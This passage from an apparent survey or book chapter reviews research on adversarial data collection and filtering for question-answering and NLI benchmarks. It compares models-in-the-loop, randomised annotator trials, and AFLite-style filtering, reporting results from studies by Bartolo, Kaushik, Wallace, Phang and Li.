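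On the RoBERTa-collected test, however, the advantage of RoBERTa-collected over BiDAF-collected data grew from 1.1 to 3.5 points. The RoBERTa-collected questions, which had been the worst of the three training sets on the BiDAF-collected test, became the best on every adversarial test. Bartolo and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on RoBERTa-collected questions overfits to their peculiarities, and that adding standard questions reduces the overfitting.

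The best model to use in the loop therefore depends on what other data is used in training. Data collected with a weak model was more useful when training used only adversarial questions. When training also included plenty of standard data, the stronger model had a small advantage. BERT's results show much the same change. After training on SQuAD and questions collected against BERT, BERT scored 54.1 on the BERT-collected test. It scored 54.4 when the added questions were collected against RoBERTa instead, so even with standard data, questions collected against BERT itself gave it no advantage.

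### The kinds of question in each set

Sets with similar training value can still contain different kinds of questions. The researchers read 100 development questions from each set and labelled the kinds of reasoning they required, with up to three labels each. Comparison questions, such as "Who was elected earlier, Robert Watson or Bert Bolin?", made up 11 percent of the BiDAF sample, 1 percent of the BERT sample and 3 percent of the RoBERTa sample. With so few questions, the gap between BERT and RoBERTa could easily be chance, but the difference between BiDAF and the other two is more convincing.

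Bartolo and colleagues attribute the larger share of comparison questions in the BiDAF-collected dataset to BiDAF's weakness on such questions, which let annotators fool the model with them. They sampled questions from another dataset, DROP, and found that 60 percent involved comparisons. After training on 10,000 standard questions, BiDAF scored only 8.6 F1 on a version of DROP restricted to answers from the passage, while BERT scored 28.9 and RoBERTa 39.4.

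These questions may then have helped other models. RoBERTa's score on DROP rose from 39.4 to 55.4 after training on BiDAF-collected questions, but only to 52.6 with BERT-collected and 51.2 with RoBERTa-collected ones. This fits the explanation, though DROP was also collected with BiDAF in the loop, so the two datasets may be similar in other ways too. BERT's score of 28.9 also means it still made many errors. Annotators may have written few comparisons against it because other tricks worked better, rather than because it had mastered comparisons.

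All three sets differed from SQuAD in similar ways. The passage stated the answer almost word for word for 57 percent of SQuAD questions but only 8 percent of the BiDAF-collected ones. The longest run of words that a question shared with its passage averaged 3.0 words in SQuAD and 2.2, 2.1 and 2.0 in the three adversarial sets. Adversarial questions more often required paraphrase, outside knowledge or several steps of inference, and the last two became more common as the model got stronger. Questions beginning with "when" and "how" became rarer.

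These shared changes help to explain why RoBERTa could learn from questions that BiDAF got wrong. Annotators had to avoid the easy word matching that SQuAD rewards, whichever of the three models they faced, so each collection contained much that SQuAD lacked. The difference in comparison questions between the collections is smaller than these shared changes, but a developer who collects against only one model might lose material of this kind.

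### Pooling the three sets

Another way to involve several models is to combine sets collected separately against each one. As with the random-draw rule, each question has to fool only one of the three models, but the annotator works against the same model throughout and can learn how it behaves. The developer also decides how much of the combined set comes from each model's collection. If each attempt had gone to a randomly chosen model, with the same success rates, about 39 percent of the successful questions would have come from attempts against BiDAF and 29 percent from attempts against RoBERTa.

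When RoBERTa was trained on SQuAD and all three adversarial sets, it scored between 3.5 and 6.8 points higher on the adversarial tests than its best result with SQuAD and a single set. BERT scored between 3.0 and 7.8 points higher. But the three sets together had 30,000 questions and each single set had 10,000, so more questions collected against any one model might have produced much of the gain. Bartolo and colleagues had no set of 30,000 questions collected against one model, and they reported no results for a combined set cut to 10,000.

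A follow-up to *Beat the AI* offers an indirect check. In *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021), the researchers trained a question-writing model on each set in turn and on the pool. They had each version generate 87,598 questions and trained RoBERTa on these generated questions alone. The F1 scores were:

| Source for the question-writing model | BiDAF-collected test | BERT-collected test | RoBERTa-collected test |
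|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF-collected | 56.5 | 43.8 | 32.5 |
| BERT-collected | 51.1 | 40.6 | 29.5 |
| RoBERTa-collected | 47.9 | 37.5 | 32.0 |
| All three | 53.0 | 40.9 | 33.3 |

The pooled set did slightly better than the average of its parts but scored below the BiDAF-collected set on two of the three tests, even though its question-writing model had learned from three times as many human questions. With the final amount of data held equal, pooling seems to protect against choosing a poor source rather than greatly improve results. However, machine-written questions are an imperfect substitute for human ones. The researchers examined 30 questions from each version and found that the intended answer did not fit 17 percent of the pooled questions and 30 percent of the BiDAF questions.

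The same study trained ELECTRA, a model absent from all three collections, on SQuAD and the human-written pool. ELECTRA scored 76.5, 68.1 and 58.0 F1 on the three adversarial tests, ordered from the weakest model in the loop to the strongest. RoBERTa, retrained on the same data, scored 73.9, 64.8 and 53.1. The growing gap could mean that the last test is unfair to RoBERTa, or that a better model's advantage grows on harder questions. ELECTRA's exact match score on the BiDAF-collected test was 62.2 percent, close to the 62.6 percent that Bartolo and colleagues measured for people. Questions collected against a weak model may still be useful for training when they are no longer a hard test.

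The results after pooling also suggest that the test questions may be unfair to the model used to collect them. After training on all the data combined, BERT outscored RoBERTa on the RoBERTa-collected questions by 54.2 to 52.7, while RoBERTa outscored BERT on the BERT-collected questions by 65.1 to 62.2. Bartolo and colleagues suggest that each kind of model may have weaknesses that training does not remove.

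Neither BERT nor RoBERTa was in the loop for the BiDAF-collected test, so it helps to separate a model's weaknesses from its general ability. RoBERTa led by 3.1 points on that test and by 2.9 on BERT's own test, so BERT shows no clear handicap after training on the pool. On RoBERTa's own test, RoBERTa trailed by 1.5 points, a drop of more than four points from its lead on the other two. BERT also scored higher on RoBERTa's test in every other training condition. Adversarial training raised both models' scores by more than 20 points but did not remove RoBERTa's disadvantage, so ranking them by this test alone would still put them in the wrong order for most other adversarial questions.

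Kiela and colleagues report that the next round of question collection, on Dynabench, put a stronger model in the loop, a RoBERTa trained on SQuAD and all three sets together. Annotators still worked against a single model, not the ensemble suggested earlier.

### What the comparison cannot separate

BiDAF differs from BERT and RoBERTa in architecture, pretraining and strength. A study of architecture would need models with different designs that do equally well on SQuAD, and the three collections include no such pair. BiDAF-collected questions are good training data, but this could be because the model is weak, because it is an older network, or because the labels in that set are slightly cleaner.

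All three models also learned the task from SQuAD. They could therefore share weaknesses that come from SQuAD, such as a reliance on word matching, which would make questions collected against one model useful to the others. The high transfer between sets is good evidence that models trained on the same data can learn from one another's errors. It is weaker evidence about a model with different training data, whose errors might have led annotators to write different kinds of questions. An ensemble of several architectures would have the same limitation if all its members learned from the same dataset.

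There was also only one collection for each model. The seed experiment suggests that a second collection against a retrained BERT would have kept somewhat different questions, but there is no measure of how much two BERT-collected sets would differ. This makes it hard to say how much of the difference between the BERT and RoBERTa sets came from the models. The annotators could matter too, since all had practised against BiDAF to qualify, and the three collections were separate experiments with no reported random assignment of annotators to models.

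## Parallel trials in which annotators face different models or none

In the matched collections, the annotators may have differed as well as the models. The randomised trial by Kaushik and colleagues rules this out and shows how much steering and selection each contribute to the data's value for training. Its 741 question writers all used the same 10,000 passages, and each of the three groups (facing BERT, facing ELECTRA or writing with no model) produced about 50,000 questions.

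For each model, the comparison is again among three training sets: the fooling set, a random draw from everything the same annotators wrote (the unselected set), and a random draw from the questions written with no model (the standard set). Each set has 11,300 questions in the BERT comparison and 14,600 in the ELECTRA comparison.

### Where the training gain comes from

Annotators did not face RoBERTa in either comparison, so its results show whether the data are useful beyond the model they did face. On test questions that had fooled BERT, RoBERTa's exact match was 42.9 percent after training on the standard set (the paper's text gives 42.0), 48.0 after the unselected set and 49.2 after the fooling set. Steering therefore accounts for 5.1 points of the 6.3-point gain, and selection for 1.2.

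This slightly understates the effect of selection, because roughly a quarter of the questions written against BERT fooled it, and the unselected set includes a proportional share of them. Correcting for that would not change the result much. Most of the benefit came from having people try to beat a model, and questions that didn't fool the model were nearly as useful as those that did.

The same pattern appears on the development questions of AdversarialQA. RoBERTa's F1 scores were:

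| RoBERTa trained on | BiDAF-collected | BERT-collected | RoBERTa-collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard set, BERT comparison | 55.0 | 32.1 | 23.4 |
| Unselected set, BERT | 63.4 | 43.6 | 31.6 |
| Fooling set, BERT | 61.9 | 42.5 | 32.2 |
| Standard set, ELECTRA comparison | 56.8 | 35.4 | 23.9 |
| Unselected set, ELECTRA | 63.0 | 41.5 | 27.2 |
| Fooling set, ELECTRA | 62.4 | 40.8 | 27.7 |

In the BERT comparison, the unselected set beat the standard set by 8 to 12 points. Keeping only the questions that fooled the model raised the score by 0.6 points on one test and lowered it on the other two.

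Selection lowered scores much more on the 12 other question-answering datasets that Kaushik and colleagues used for testing, which cover material as varied as biomedical papers, news and film plots. In the BERT comparison, RoBERTa averaged 57.5 F1 across the 12 after training on the standard set, 55.6 after the unselected set and 51.0 after the fooling set. Of the 6.5 points lost, steering accounts for about 2 and selection for more than 4. BERT's own average fell similarly, from 46.3 to 42.7 to 35.1.

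The fooling set beat the standard set on only one of the 12 datasets, DROP, which has many comparison questions. RoBERTa scored 38.9 on DROP after training on the standard set, 46.8 after the fooling set and 51.2 after the unselected set.

Adding plenty of standard data removed most of the harm from adversarial questions in the matched collections, but only part of it here. The models in the loop had been trained on 23,100 existing questions, and RoBERTa trained on those alone averaged 59.1 on the 12 datasets. Adding the standard set raised the average to 61.4 and the unselected set raised it to 60.3, but the fooling set lowered it to 55.8. Standard data may have helped less here because the existing questions outnumbered the new ones by only two to one, compared with almost nine to one in *Beat the AI*. Wrong labels may also have contributed.

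These results favour keeping every correctly labelled example the annotators write. Requiring an example to fool every model in an ensemble makes selection stricter, but selection helped little on adversarial tests and lowered performance on other tests more than any other part of the process did. If an ensemble improves training data, it will more likely do so by changing what annotators try.

### BERT and ELECTRA as opponents

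Data collected against ELECTRA helped RoBERTa less than data collected against BERT. Compared with training on the matching standard set, training on the unselected BERT questions raised RoBERTa's scores on the three AdversarialQA tests by 8.4, 11.5 and 8.2 points, and training on the unselected ELECTRA questions raised them by 6.2, 6.1 and 3.3. When the researchers added the 23,100 existing questions to every set, the BERT questions raised scores by between 6 and 9 points, while the ELECTRA questions raised them by 2.6 and 3.7 on the first two tests and not at all on the third.

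The two comparisons also differ in size and passages, but neither difference explains the result well. The ELECTRA sets are 29 percent larger, and they weight the passages differently because each passage contributes as many questions as fooled the model. The standard sets have the same sizes and passage weights as the sets they accompany, and the standard set from the ELECTRA comparison trained a slightly better RoBERTa. If size and passages were driving the result, the ELECTRA questions should have trained a better RoBERTa too.

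The model in the loop is therefore the most likely cause. Random assignment makes this better evidence that training data depends on the model than the matched collections could provide, but here too there was only one collection per model.

The ELECTRA model in the loop was weak, so this is not a comparison between an older model and a better one. It scored 60.9 F1 on the questions written with no model, while BERT, trained on the same 23,100 questions, scored 78.5. Both had done about equally well on held-out questions from their original dataset (81.2 and 80.5). Annotators also seem to have fooled ELECTRA more often, since its fooling set was larger. They may have needed less ingenuity to do so, and written less instructive questions as a result. But a weak model in the loop doesn't always have this effect, because BiDAF was also weak and RoBERTa learned a great deal from questions written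 against it.

The models that had been in the loop gained little from their own group's questions. BERT's F1 on the AdversarialQA tests rose by less than 2 points when it was trained on the unselected BERT questions instead of the standard ones. On questions that had fooled it, ELECTRA scored 44.0 after training on the fooling set and 43.7 after training on the standard set. Taken at face value, this would mean that a model's errors are more useful for training other models than for training the model itself.

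The results for BERT and ELECTRA may be unreliable. BERT scored 43.8 on the BiDAF-collected questions after training on 11,300 standard questions, but only 23.8 after training on 14,600. ELECTRA's score fell from 49.3 to 33.3 with the same change. More data of the same kind should not have lowered scores by 16 or 20 points, so either the training settings changed or the runs were unstable. RoBERTa shows no such drop, so its results deserve the most weight here.

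### The two routes in a test set

Selection contributes much more when the questions are used as a test. The appendix of Kaushik and colleagues' paper gives scores for three models trained on 14,600 of the existing questions, which no one had written against a model in the trial. Comparing their F1 scores on the three kinds of test question shows how much harder each route makes the test, and for whom:

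| Model | Standard questions | Unselected questions written against ELECTRA | Questions that fooled ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 70.5 | 64.4 | 50.7 |
| RoBERTa | 79.0 | 74.9 | 63.3 |
| ELECTRA, retrained | 74.7 | 63.9 | 40.9 |

Selecting only the questions that fooled the model in the loop lowered RoBERTa's score by 11.6 points, BERT's by 13.7 and the retrained ELECTRA's by 23.0. None of these was the exact model in the loop, so ELECTRA's extra loss is a penalty on models of its type. The penalty is large enough to change the ranking. ELECTRA leads BERT by about 4 points on standard questions but trails it by almost 10 on the selected ones.

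Steering seems to show the same bias, with losses of 4.1 points for RoBERTa, 6.1 for BERT and 10.8 for ELECTRA. However, the ELECTRA that annotators faced lost only 3.1 points between the standard and unselected questions, less than BERT or RoBERTa trained on the same full set. It is odd that annotators would have found weaknesses that lowered the retrained copies' scores more than the original's. The original may have had less room to fall because it scored low on standard questions, but the trial does not show how far steering targets one particular model.

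A developer who has saved all the questions can later score them with other models and select a different test set, but no such filtering can recover the questions that annotators would have written if they had faced a different model.

*Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks* (2022) gives an idea of how this happens. It draws on its team's experience of writing questions against a model in a shared task, and recommends practice runs before collection starts so that annotators can form hypotheses about what the model handles badly, such as recognising names or working out what a pronoun refers to. Several annotators who practise against the same model might settle on the same hypotheses, and the paper suggests that their productivity could rise as their confidence aligns. That would make collection faster, but could also make the questions more specific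 to the model.

### A trial with almost no selection

If steering accounts for most of the benefit of adversarial data, the data should help even when annotators rarely fool the model. A later trial, *Models in the Loop* (Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, 2021), comes close to testing this. It randomly assigned workers to 20 ways of writing questions and collected 2,000 training questions with confirmed answers under each. In the two basic conditions, workers wrote either with no model or against an ELECTRA model trained on SQuAD, AdversarialQA and machine-written questions. Those facing the model earned a bonus for each question that fooled it, but the researchers kept all valid questions, including those the model answered correctly.

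Annotators fooled this ELECTRA with only 1.86 percent of their questions, or about 37 in a set of 2,000. The model got 0.63 percent of the standard questions wrong. The researchers then trained a fresh ELECTRA on each set. On the AdversarialQA tests, the model trained on adversarial questions had F1 scores of 53.0, 34.2 and 26.9, compared with 43.5, 28.3 and 21.1 for the model trained on standard questions. The 37 or so fooling questions are unlikely to have produced gains of 6 to 10 points by themselves. Writing against the model took only slightly longer, with a median of 61.5 seconds per question compared with 57.2.

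In some other conditions, a language model suggested questions that annotators could accept, edit or ignore. When the suggestions were questions that ELECTRA had answered wrongly, and annotators were not trying to fool a model, the share of model errors in the finished data rose to 4.02 percent. A model trained on this data scored 45.5, 26.1 and 20.0 on the same tests, worse than one trained on the ordinary adversarial questions. Here too, a higher fooling rate did not mean better training data, although people may also write differently when they edit a machine's suggestions than when they start from nothing.

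On the 12 datasets that Kaushik and colleagues had used, training on the adversarial questions gave an average F1 of 58.8, compared with 52.0 for the standard questions, and scored higher on every dataset. This is the reverse of their result. Keeping the unsuccessful questions can explain only part of the disagreement, because RoBERTa lost about 2 points in the earlier trial even with the unselected set.

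Dataset size is one possible explanation for the remaining difference. Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues note that adversarial data tends to help more when there is little of it, and they had 2,000 questions per condition, while the earlier trial had at least 11,300. The model their annotators faced was also much stronger and had already been trained on adversarial questions, so familiar tricks would have failed and annotators had to find others. The paper gives one score per condition and does not report the spread across seeds. This matters because two datasets account for much of the average gain: SearchQA rose by 20 points and DROP by 15. Without them, the average gain would be 4.7 points instead of 6.9. Adding 2,000 SQuAD questions to each set reduced the average gain to 4.0 points.

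The trial used only one model, so it measures the effect of having a model in the loop but not how the choice of model changes the data. Its result is still encouraging for ensembles, because annotators would often fail to fool several capable models, and the examples from failed attempts appear to be useful training data.

### A fixed opponent and an updated one

Kaushik and colleagues collected one round against each model. Wallace and colleagues asked whether the results change when collection continues for 20 rounds and the model learns from each. Their task had two labels, for whether or not a passage supports a sentence, and they used only ten passages, from books on Project Gutenberg. With so few passages, a model could improve quickly, and the 20 rounds fitted into a few weeks.

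Three groups of annotators worked in parallel, at the same times of day, and nobody could join more than one group. The first group wrote with no model. The second faced a RoBERTa model that stayed the same throughout, and the third faced one that the researchers updated after each round by training it on everything the group had written so far. Both models started out identical, already trained on three large NLI collections. Each group wrote 11,000 sentences, 550 per round. After other people checked the labels, 7,684 sentences remained from the group with no model, 7,102 from the fixed-model group and 6,911 from the updated-model group.

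For the final test, three of the researchers and five outside specialists wrote 1,000 sentences about the same passages without a model in the loop. They dropped 21 whose labels other people did not support. Leaving out the model makes the test fairer than one built from any model's errors, although the people who wrote most of it also designed the study.

Standard data gave the best results for the first four rounds, and then its benefit levelled off. By the last round, RoBERTa trained on the updated-model data reached 84.4 percent accuracy and made 26 percent fewer errors than RoBERTa trained on the standard data, which implies an accuracy of about 79 percent for the latter. Training on the fixed-model data gave an accuracy between these two. All three differences were statistically significant. People averaged 93.2 percent, 8.8 points above the best model.

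The adversarial groups reached these results with fewer usable sentences. Each sentence cost about twice as much to collect, but Wallace and colleagues judge that a small set of adversarial examples was still better value than a large set of standard ones. Because these groups' data included sentences that had not fooled the model, the study again concerns steering much more than selection.

The fixed and updated models steered annotators differently. Annotators fooled the fixed model at a roughly constant rate across the 20 rounds, so whatever worked early kept working. Success against the updated model fell, and only in that group did sentences grow more grammatically complex from round to round. Sentences written against the updated model averaged 12.1 words, compared with 10.9 against the fixed model and 10.1 with no model. They were also the least alike, scoring 39.5 on a measure of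 how closely each sentence resembled its nearest neighbour in the data, compared with 41.2 for the no-model group and 41.9 for the fixed-model group. Annotators facing the fixed model thus wrote slightly more repetitive sentences than those facing no model, as one would expect if they reused their best tricks.

However, using a fixed model was enough to remove some of the shortcuts. A model given only the sentence, without the passage, predicted the label correctly 75.4 percent of the time on the standard data, 69.3 percent on the fixed-model data, and 69.7 percent on the updated-model data.

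Updating the model makes an old trick less effective, because the next version has trained on examples of it. Annotators must then find another, so over many rounds the data cover the weaknesses of a series of models. But every model in the series was a RoBERTa with the same architecture, pretraining text and early training on NLI. Annotators could keep exploiting any weakness that further training did not repair, and the data might never cover weaknesses that RoBERTa did not have. A mixture of architectures would present annotators with several sets of weaknesses at the same time. Wallace and colleagues point out that they used a single target model, and no group in their study faced a mixture.

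They did test the data on one model that had not been in the loop, ALBERT, a later relative of BERT. It scored 69.1 percent before training on any of the new sentences. After training on all 20 rounds, it reached 83.1 percent with the standard data, 84.6 with the fixed-model data and 85.8 with the updated-model data. The three datasets ranked in the same order for RoBERTa, so the value of the adversarial data did not depend on training the model that had been in the loop.

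The advantage of the updated-model data over the standard data shrank from about 5.5 points with RoBERTa to 2.7 with ALBERT. About half of the benefit carried over, which is consistent with partial model dependence. ALBERT may also have had less to gain from better data because it is a stronger learner and did well even with the standard sentences. The differences for ALBERT are small. The 2.7 points amount to about 26 sentences in this test, and the gap between the fixed-model and updated-model data is about 12 sentences.

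The benefit didn't extend to other passages either. The researchers tested the final RoBERTa models on HANS, which is designed to catch models that rely on word overlap, and on part of MNLI, a large NLI collection drawn from many kinds of text. Models trained on data from any of the three groups were about as accurate as the model had been before the study began. After twenty rounds, adversarial data did help on a test that nobody had written against a model, which it had not done in Kaushik and colleagues' earlier trial. But that test used the same ten passages as the training data, so the result doesn't contradict the earlier trial's losses on unfamiliar datasets.

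### Stronger opponents and human quality

An earlier study, *Trick Me If You Can* (2018), had 115 people write quiz questions against one of two systems. They wrote 807 questions against a system that searches for matching text and 406 against a neural network. Experienced quiz players found the questions quite fair. In a contest with 60 adversarial and 60 standard questions, they correctly answered 89.7 percent of the adversarial ones and 84.2 percent of the standard ones.

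Sung, Mondal and Boyd-Graber (2024), in *How the Advent of Ubiquitous Large Language Models both Stymie and Turbocharge*, report that large language models are harder to defeat than earlier models, and that writers sometimes resort to tricks that leave a question ambiguous, subjective or confusing to people as well. A writing contest described in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) produced 399 questions, of which 182 survived editing and filtering. If a similar share failed in a trial with several strong models, the sets of questions written against each model could differ in quality as well as in the weaknesses they target, so the researchers would have to check every set equally strictly.

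The robotics experiment in *Adversarial Data Collection* (2025) used no opposing model, so no model's errors determined what went into the dataset. Instead, one person guided a robot through a task while another disturbed the scene or changed the instructions. A robot model trained on only 20 percent of this data handled new positions and disturbances better than one trained on all of the conventional data. The result fits the evidence from question writing that much of the benefit comes from people trying to make a task difficult. However, disturbing a robot's workspace is very different from writing a question, and no one has yet compared human and model adversaries on the same task.

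## Filtering a fixed pool of examples with different models

In the collections described above, changing the model in the loop changed both what annotators wrote and what researchers kept. In adversarial filtering, every model judges the same pool of examples, so apart from random variation, any difference between the resulting datasets comes from selection. Filtering also needs no paid writers, so one study could compare 18 models, while *Beat the AI* compared three.

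### How AFLite works

Much of this research uses an algorithm called AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced it to build a test of commonsense reasoning, and Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, analysed it and applied it to other data. A neural network turns each example into a list of numbers, called its representation. If a very simple classifier can predict the label from those numbers, the example is easy for that network, perhaps because it contains a shortcut. The algorithm removes such examples as follows:

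1. Fine-tune the filtering model on a small part of the data and set that part aside. *WinoGrande* used about 6,000 of its 53,000 examples for this.
2. Run the model on all the other examples and store their representations.
3. Train a weak classifier, usually a linear one, on a random subset of the representations, and have it predict the labels of the examples outside the subset. Do this many times with new subsets.
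4. Score each example by the share of these predictions that were right.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, up to a fixed number, provided that they reach a threshold.
6. Repeat from step 3 with the remaining examples, until few of them reach the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to a chosen size.

Suppose that 40 of the classifiers predict an example's label and 34 are right. The example's score is 34/40, or 0.85, so a threshold of 0.75 would allow the algorithm to remove it.

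AFLite combines the votes of many classifiers, but they all use one model's representations, so it is not an ensemble of the kind Kiela and colleagues proposed. The repetition still makes the filter stricter. RoBERTa scored 72.1 percent when Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI in a single pass with a single model, and 62.6 percent on an AFLite set of the same size.

They also filtered SNLI with three different models: ESIM, which is older than BERT, then BERT and RoBERTa. They trained and tested several models on each version, with these accuracies in percent:

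| Tested | No filter | Filtered with ESIM | Filtered with BERT | Filtered with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 88.7 | 61.5 | 54.2 | 51.9 |
| BERT | 91.3 | 74.7 | 61.8 | 57.0 |
| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 78.9 | 71.4 | 62.6 |
| People | 88.1 | 82.3 | 80.3 | 77.8 |

The smaller training sets explain little of this, since all three models stayed above 85 percent after training on a random sample as small as the smallest filtered set. Stronger filters made the data harder for all three models, but by different amounts. Replacing ESIM with BERT as the filter lowered BERT's score by 12.9 points and RoBERTa's by 7.5. Replacing BERT with RoBERTa then lowered RoBERTa's score by 8.8 points and BERT's by 4.8. The models ranked in the same order under every filter, but RoBERTa's lead over BERT shrank from 9.6 points when BERT was the filter to 5.6 when RoBERTa was.

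Filtered data can also be useful for training. RoBERTa did much better on HANS, the test for reliance on word overlap, when trained on the third of SNLI selected using its own representations than when trained on a random third. Its accuracy on the three kinds of trick sentence was 94.1, 46.3 and 38.5 percent, compared with 56.6, 19.6 and 13.8 percent. This result looks more favorable to selection than those of Kaushik and colleagues, but HANS tests for the sort of shortcut that AFLite is meant to remove. The differences on broader diagnostic tests were small and mixed. RoBERTa was used both to filter the data and to train on it, so the experiment does not show whether the selected examples would help a model that was not used for filtering as much.

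### Eighteen filters on the same four datasets

Phang and colleagues made the broadest comparison of filtering models. They started with four datasets built without an adversarial model: the NLI datasets MNLI and SNLI, and the multiple-choice commonsense datasets Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. They filtered each dataset with each of 18 pretrained models, which ranged from 45 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and then tested all 18 models on every filtered set.

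They changed AFLite slightly because they were interested in test sets. The weak classifiers learned only from training examples but also classified the test examples, and each round could remove any number of test examples. The first round usually removed more than half of them.

Phang and colleagues did the filtering with a copy of each model trained on only a tenth of the NLI training data, or on 5,000 of the commonsense questions. They then tested copies trained on nearly all of the training data. They trained three of these test copies for each model, ran the filtering three times with different samples, and averaged the results. The reported results for a model on data it filtered therefore come from new copies of the same base model, so any disadvantage is due to the base model rather than to one training run.

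Stronger filters generally lowered scores on all four datasets. Most models scored between 80 and 90 percent on the full MNLI test, but after filtering with the strongest model, a large DeBERTa, none scored above 45 percent. Random guessing among three labels gives 33 percent. Scores on the two commonsense datasets fell less and mostly stayed well above chance.

The weakest models' scores, however, rose slightly as the filters became stronger. Phang and colleagues suggest that these models rely on simple rules of thumb. A weak filter keeps the examples that break those rules, and other weak models also do worse than chance on them. A strong filter gets these examples right and so removes them.

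The ranking of the models changed with the filter, most of all on MNLI and SNLI. This may mean that filtered tests are unreliable for comparing models, or that they have become so hard that the order is mostly noise. After the strongest filters, all 18 models scored between about 35 and 45 percent on the NLI sets, so neighbouring models were on average about 0.6 points apart. If 1,000 examples survived the filter, a score of 40 percent would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, and many neighbours could swap ranks by chance. But noise among near-chance scores cannot be the whole explanation, because the exact order also varied with the filter on the commonsense datasets, where scores stayed higher and stronger models still tended to rank higher.

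Chance also does not explain why the filters' own base models fell in rank. Phang and colleagues compared each model's rank on the full test with its rank on the set that its own base model had filtered. None rose, and nearly all fell, usually by several places. The exceptions were the weakest models, which had no room to fall. If filtering had simply shuffled the ranking, models near the top would have tended to fall, but those in the lower half would have tended to rise.

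The study does not separate the effects of architecture and pretraining, because copies of the same base model share both. It supports the earlier conclusion that an ensemble benefits little from adding copies of one base model that differ only in random seed.

The disadvantage may not extend to every model related to the filter. Le Bras and colleagues used EfficientNet-B7, an image classifier, to filter ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy fell from 81.7 to 57.3 percent for the smaller EfficientNet-B3 and slightly more, from 80.6 to 53.3 percent, for ResNet-152, a classifier from another family. However, the researchers also trained both classifiers on the filtered images, which may have suited one design more than the other.

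### The same disadvantage in data that people wrote

Phang and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on standard data only and tested them on the development sets of Adversarial NLI and AdversarialQA, two datasets that annotators had written against models. On the first round of Adversarial NLI, written against BERT, about half the models scored at chance and the stronger ones did clearly better. On the second and third rounds, written against RoBERTa models trained with different random seeds, most models scored at chance, only the largest DeBERTa models scored above it, and RoBERTa-Large scored markedly below it.

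Phang and colleagues had trained this RoBERTa themselves, on different data. If varying the seed spreads the disadvantage across all copies of a base model without removing it, this RoBERTa should score low, as it did.

The results on AdversarialQA were similar but milder. Scores fell as the model in the loop got stronger, and they tended to fall more for the model in the loop than for others, but almost every model kept an F1 score above 20. Phang and colleagues draw no strong conclusion from this part of the study because only two of the 18 models, BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large, had been in the loop for either dataset.

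### Examples on which people disagree

Five people had labelled each test example in MNLI and SNLI, and an example entered the dataset if at least three of them agreed. Phang and colleagues used these labels to see which examples survive filtering. People agreed less on the examples that stronger filters kept. The examples removed in the first round had high agreement whichever model did the filtering.

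Low agreement can mean that an example is hard enough for careful people to make mistakes, that it is ambiguous, or that its label is wrong. The study does not report how common each is. Le Bras and colleagues also found that people scored lower on filtered data, with 88.1 percent on the full SNLI and 77.8 percent on the set that RoBERTa filtered.

An ensemble would not fix this, because the filters share the tendency. If three people say that a passage supports a sentence and two say that it neither supports nor contradicts it, capable models with different architectures may well all agree with the two and be marked wrong. Keeping only the examples that every model gets wrong could then make the problem worse, as it did in the earlier arithmetic for wrong labels. Majority-vote accuracy is also a poor score for such examples, since a model gets no credit for an answer that two people in five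 would give. Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more labels for these examples and testing whether models can predict how people's answers are split.

### Filtering with several models

Phang and colleagues propose, but do not test, two ways to filter with several models. AFLite could use an ensemble of diverse models, or each model could filter separately, with examples weighted according to which filters selected them. They expect this could reduce the disadvantage to any single model and perhaps make the rankings more stable. But it would require much more computation, and they accept that it would not solve the problem of disagreement among labellers.

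In *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, Li (2026) used stored answers from many models to test panels of different sizes and compositions. On BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, a task stayed in the test if fewer than half of the panel solved it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, a question stayed if no more than half of the panel answered it correctly.

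Under such a rule, a member's vote matters only when the other votes are balanced at the threshold, and the task then stays only if the member fails it. Li proves that a model's own vote therefore can't raise its score when the same answers are used for voting and scoring. Li measured the loss by comparing a member's score when it voted with its score when an outside model voted in its place. On one version of BigCodeBench, the loss fell from 4.07 points with eight members to 0.39 with 96. On MMLU, it fell from 6.48 points with eight members to 1.03 with 64.

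On BigCodeBench, the loss from a model's own vote shrank roughly in proportion to the size of the panel, like the gap between members and outsiders in the invented random-draw ensemble. It shrank more slowly on MMLU. The additional loss from having relatives on the panel did not shrink in this way, and stayed between 0.25 and 1.26 points on MMLU. Enlarging a panel therefore reduces the effect of a model's own vote more than the effect of its relatives' votes.

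Li also varied who sat on the panel. Concentrated panels had four of their eight members from a single line of models, such as Qwen. Spread panels had only one member from that line and filled the other three seats with models of similar ability from elsewhere. Models from the line that had not voted scored 0.66 points lower on the concentrated panels' tasks than on the spread panels', compared with similar outsiders. Li detected the effect for six of seven lines. This supports mixing families, though the gain is small. The comparison is between four seats and one, so it understates what a line would gain from having no seat. Li did not test whether a spread panel produces a more accurate ranking, and drew the panels at random, whereas real designers choose them.

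MMLU-Pro gives some idea of the combined effect of noise and of models being related to the filtering models. It removed the MMLU questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly, and people later reviewed the rest. Li compared the rankings of 75 models on all the questions and on those that survived. Five of the 75 had served as filters, and the other 70 were unrelated to the filtering models. Of the 2,775 pairs of models, 261 changed order, compared with 16 to 39 in random subsets of the same size. Among the 35 models that scored at least 30 percent on the surviving questions, where guessing gives 25 percent, only 7 of 595 pairs changed order, which random subsets would also produce.

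Most of the reordering among these systems was thus noise in scores near chance, as in the second reading of Phang and colleagues' results. But when Li added 79 descendants of the filtering models, 36 reversals were too large to be explained by sampling error. In each, the system that fell behind descended from the smaller Llama 2 models, which had supplied four of the eight votes in the filter. The later human review may also have contributed, but the released data do not show which questions it removed.

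An ensemble's selection rule also has to leave enough examples. *DeepBias* (2026), a system that generates tests of social bias for models that read text and images, uses five models so that the test will reveal weaknesses they share. It decides which examples succeeded by a vote of the five models, because too few examples would have qualified if each had to trigger bias in all five.

### SWAG, HellaSwag and models that did not yet exist

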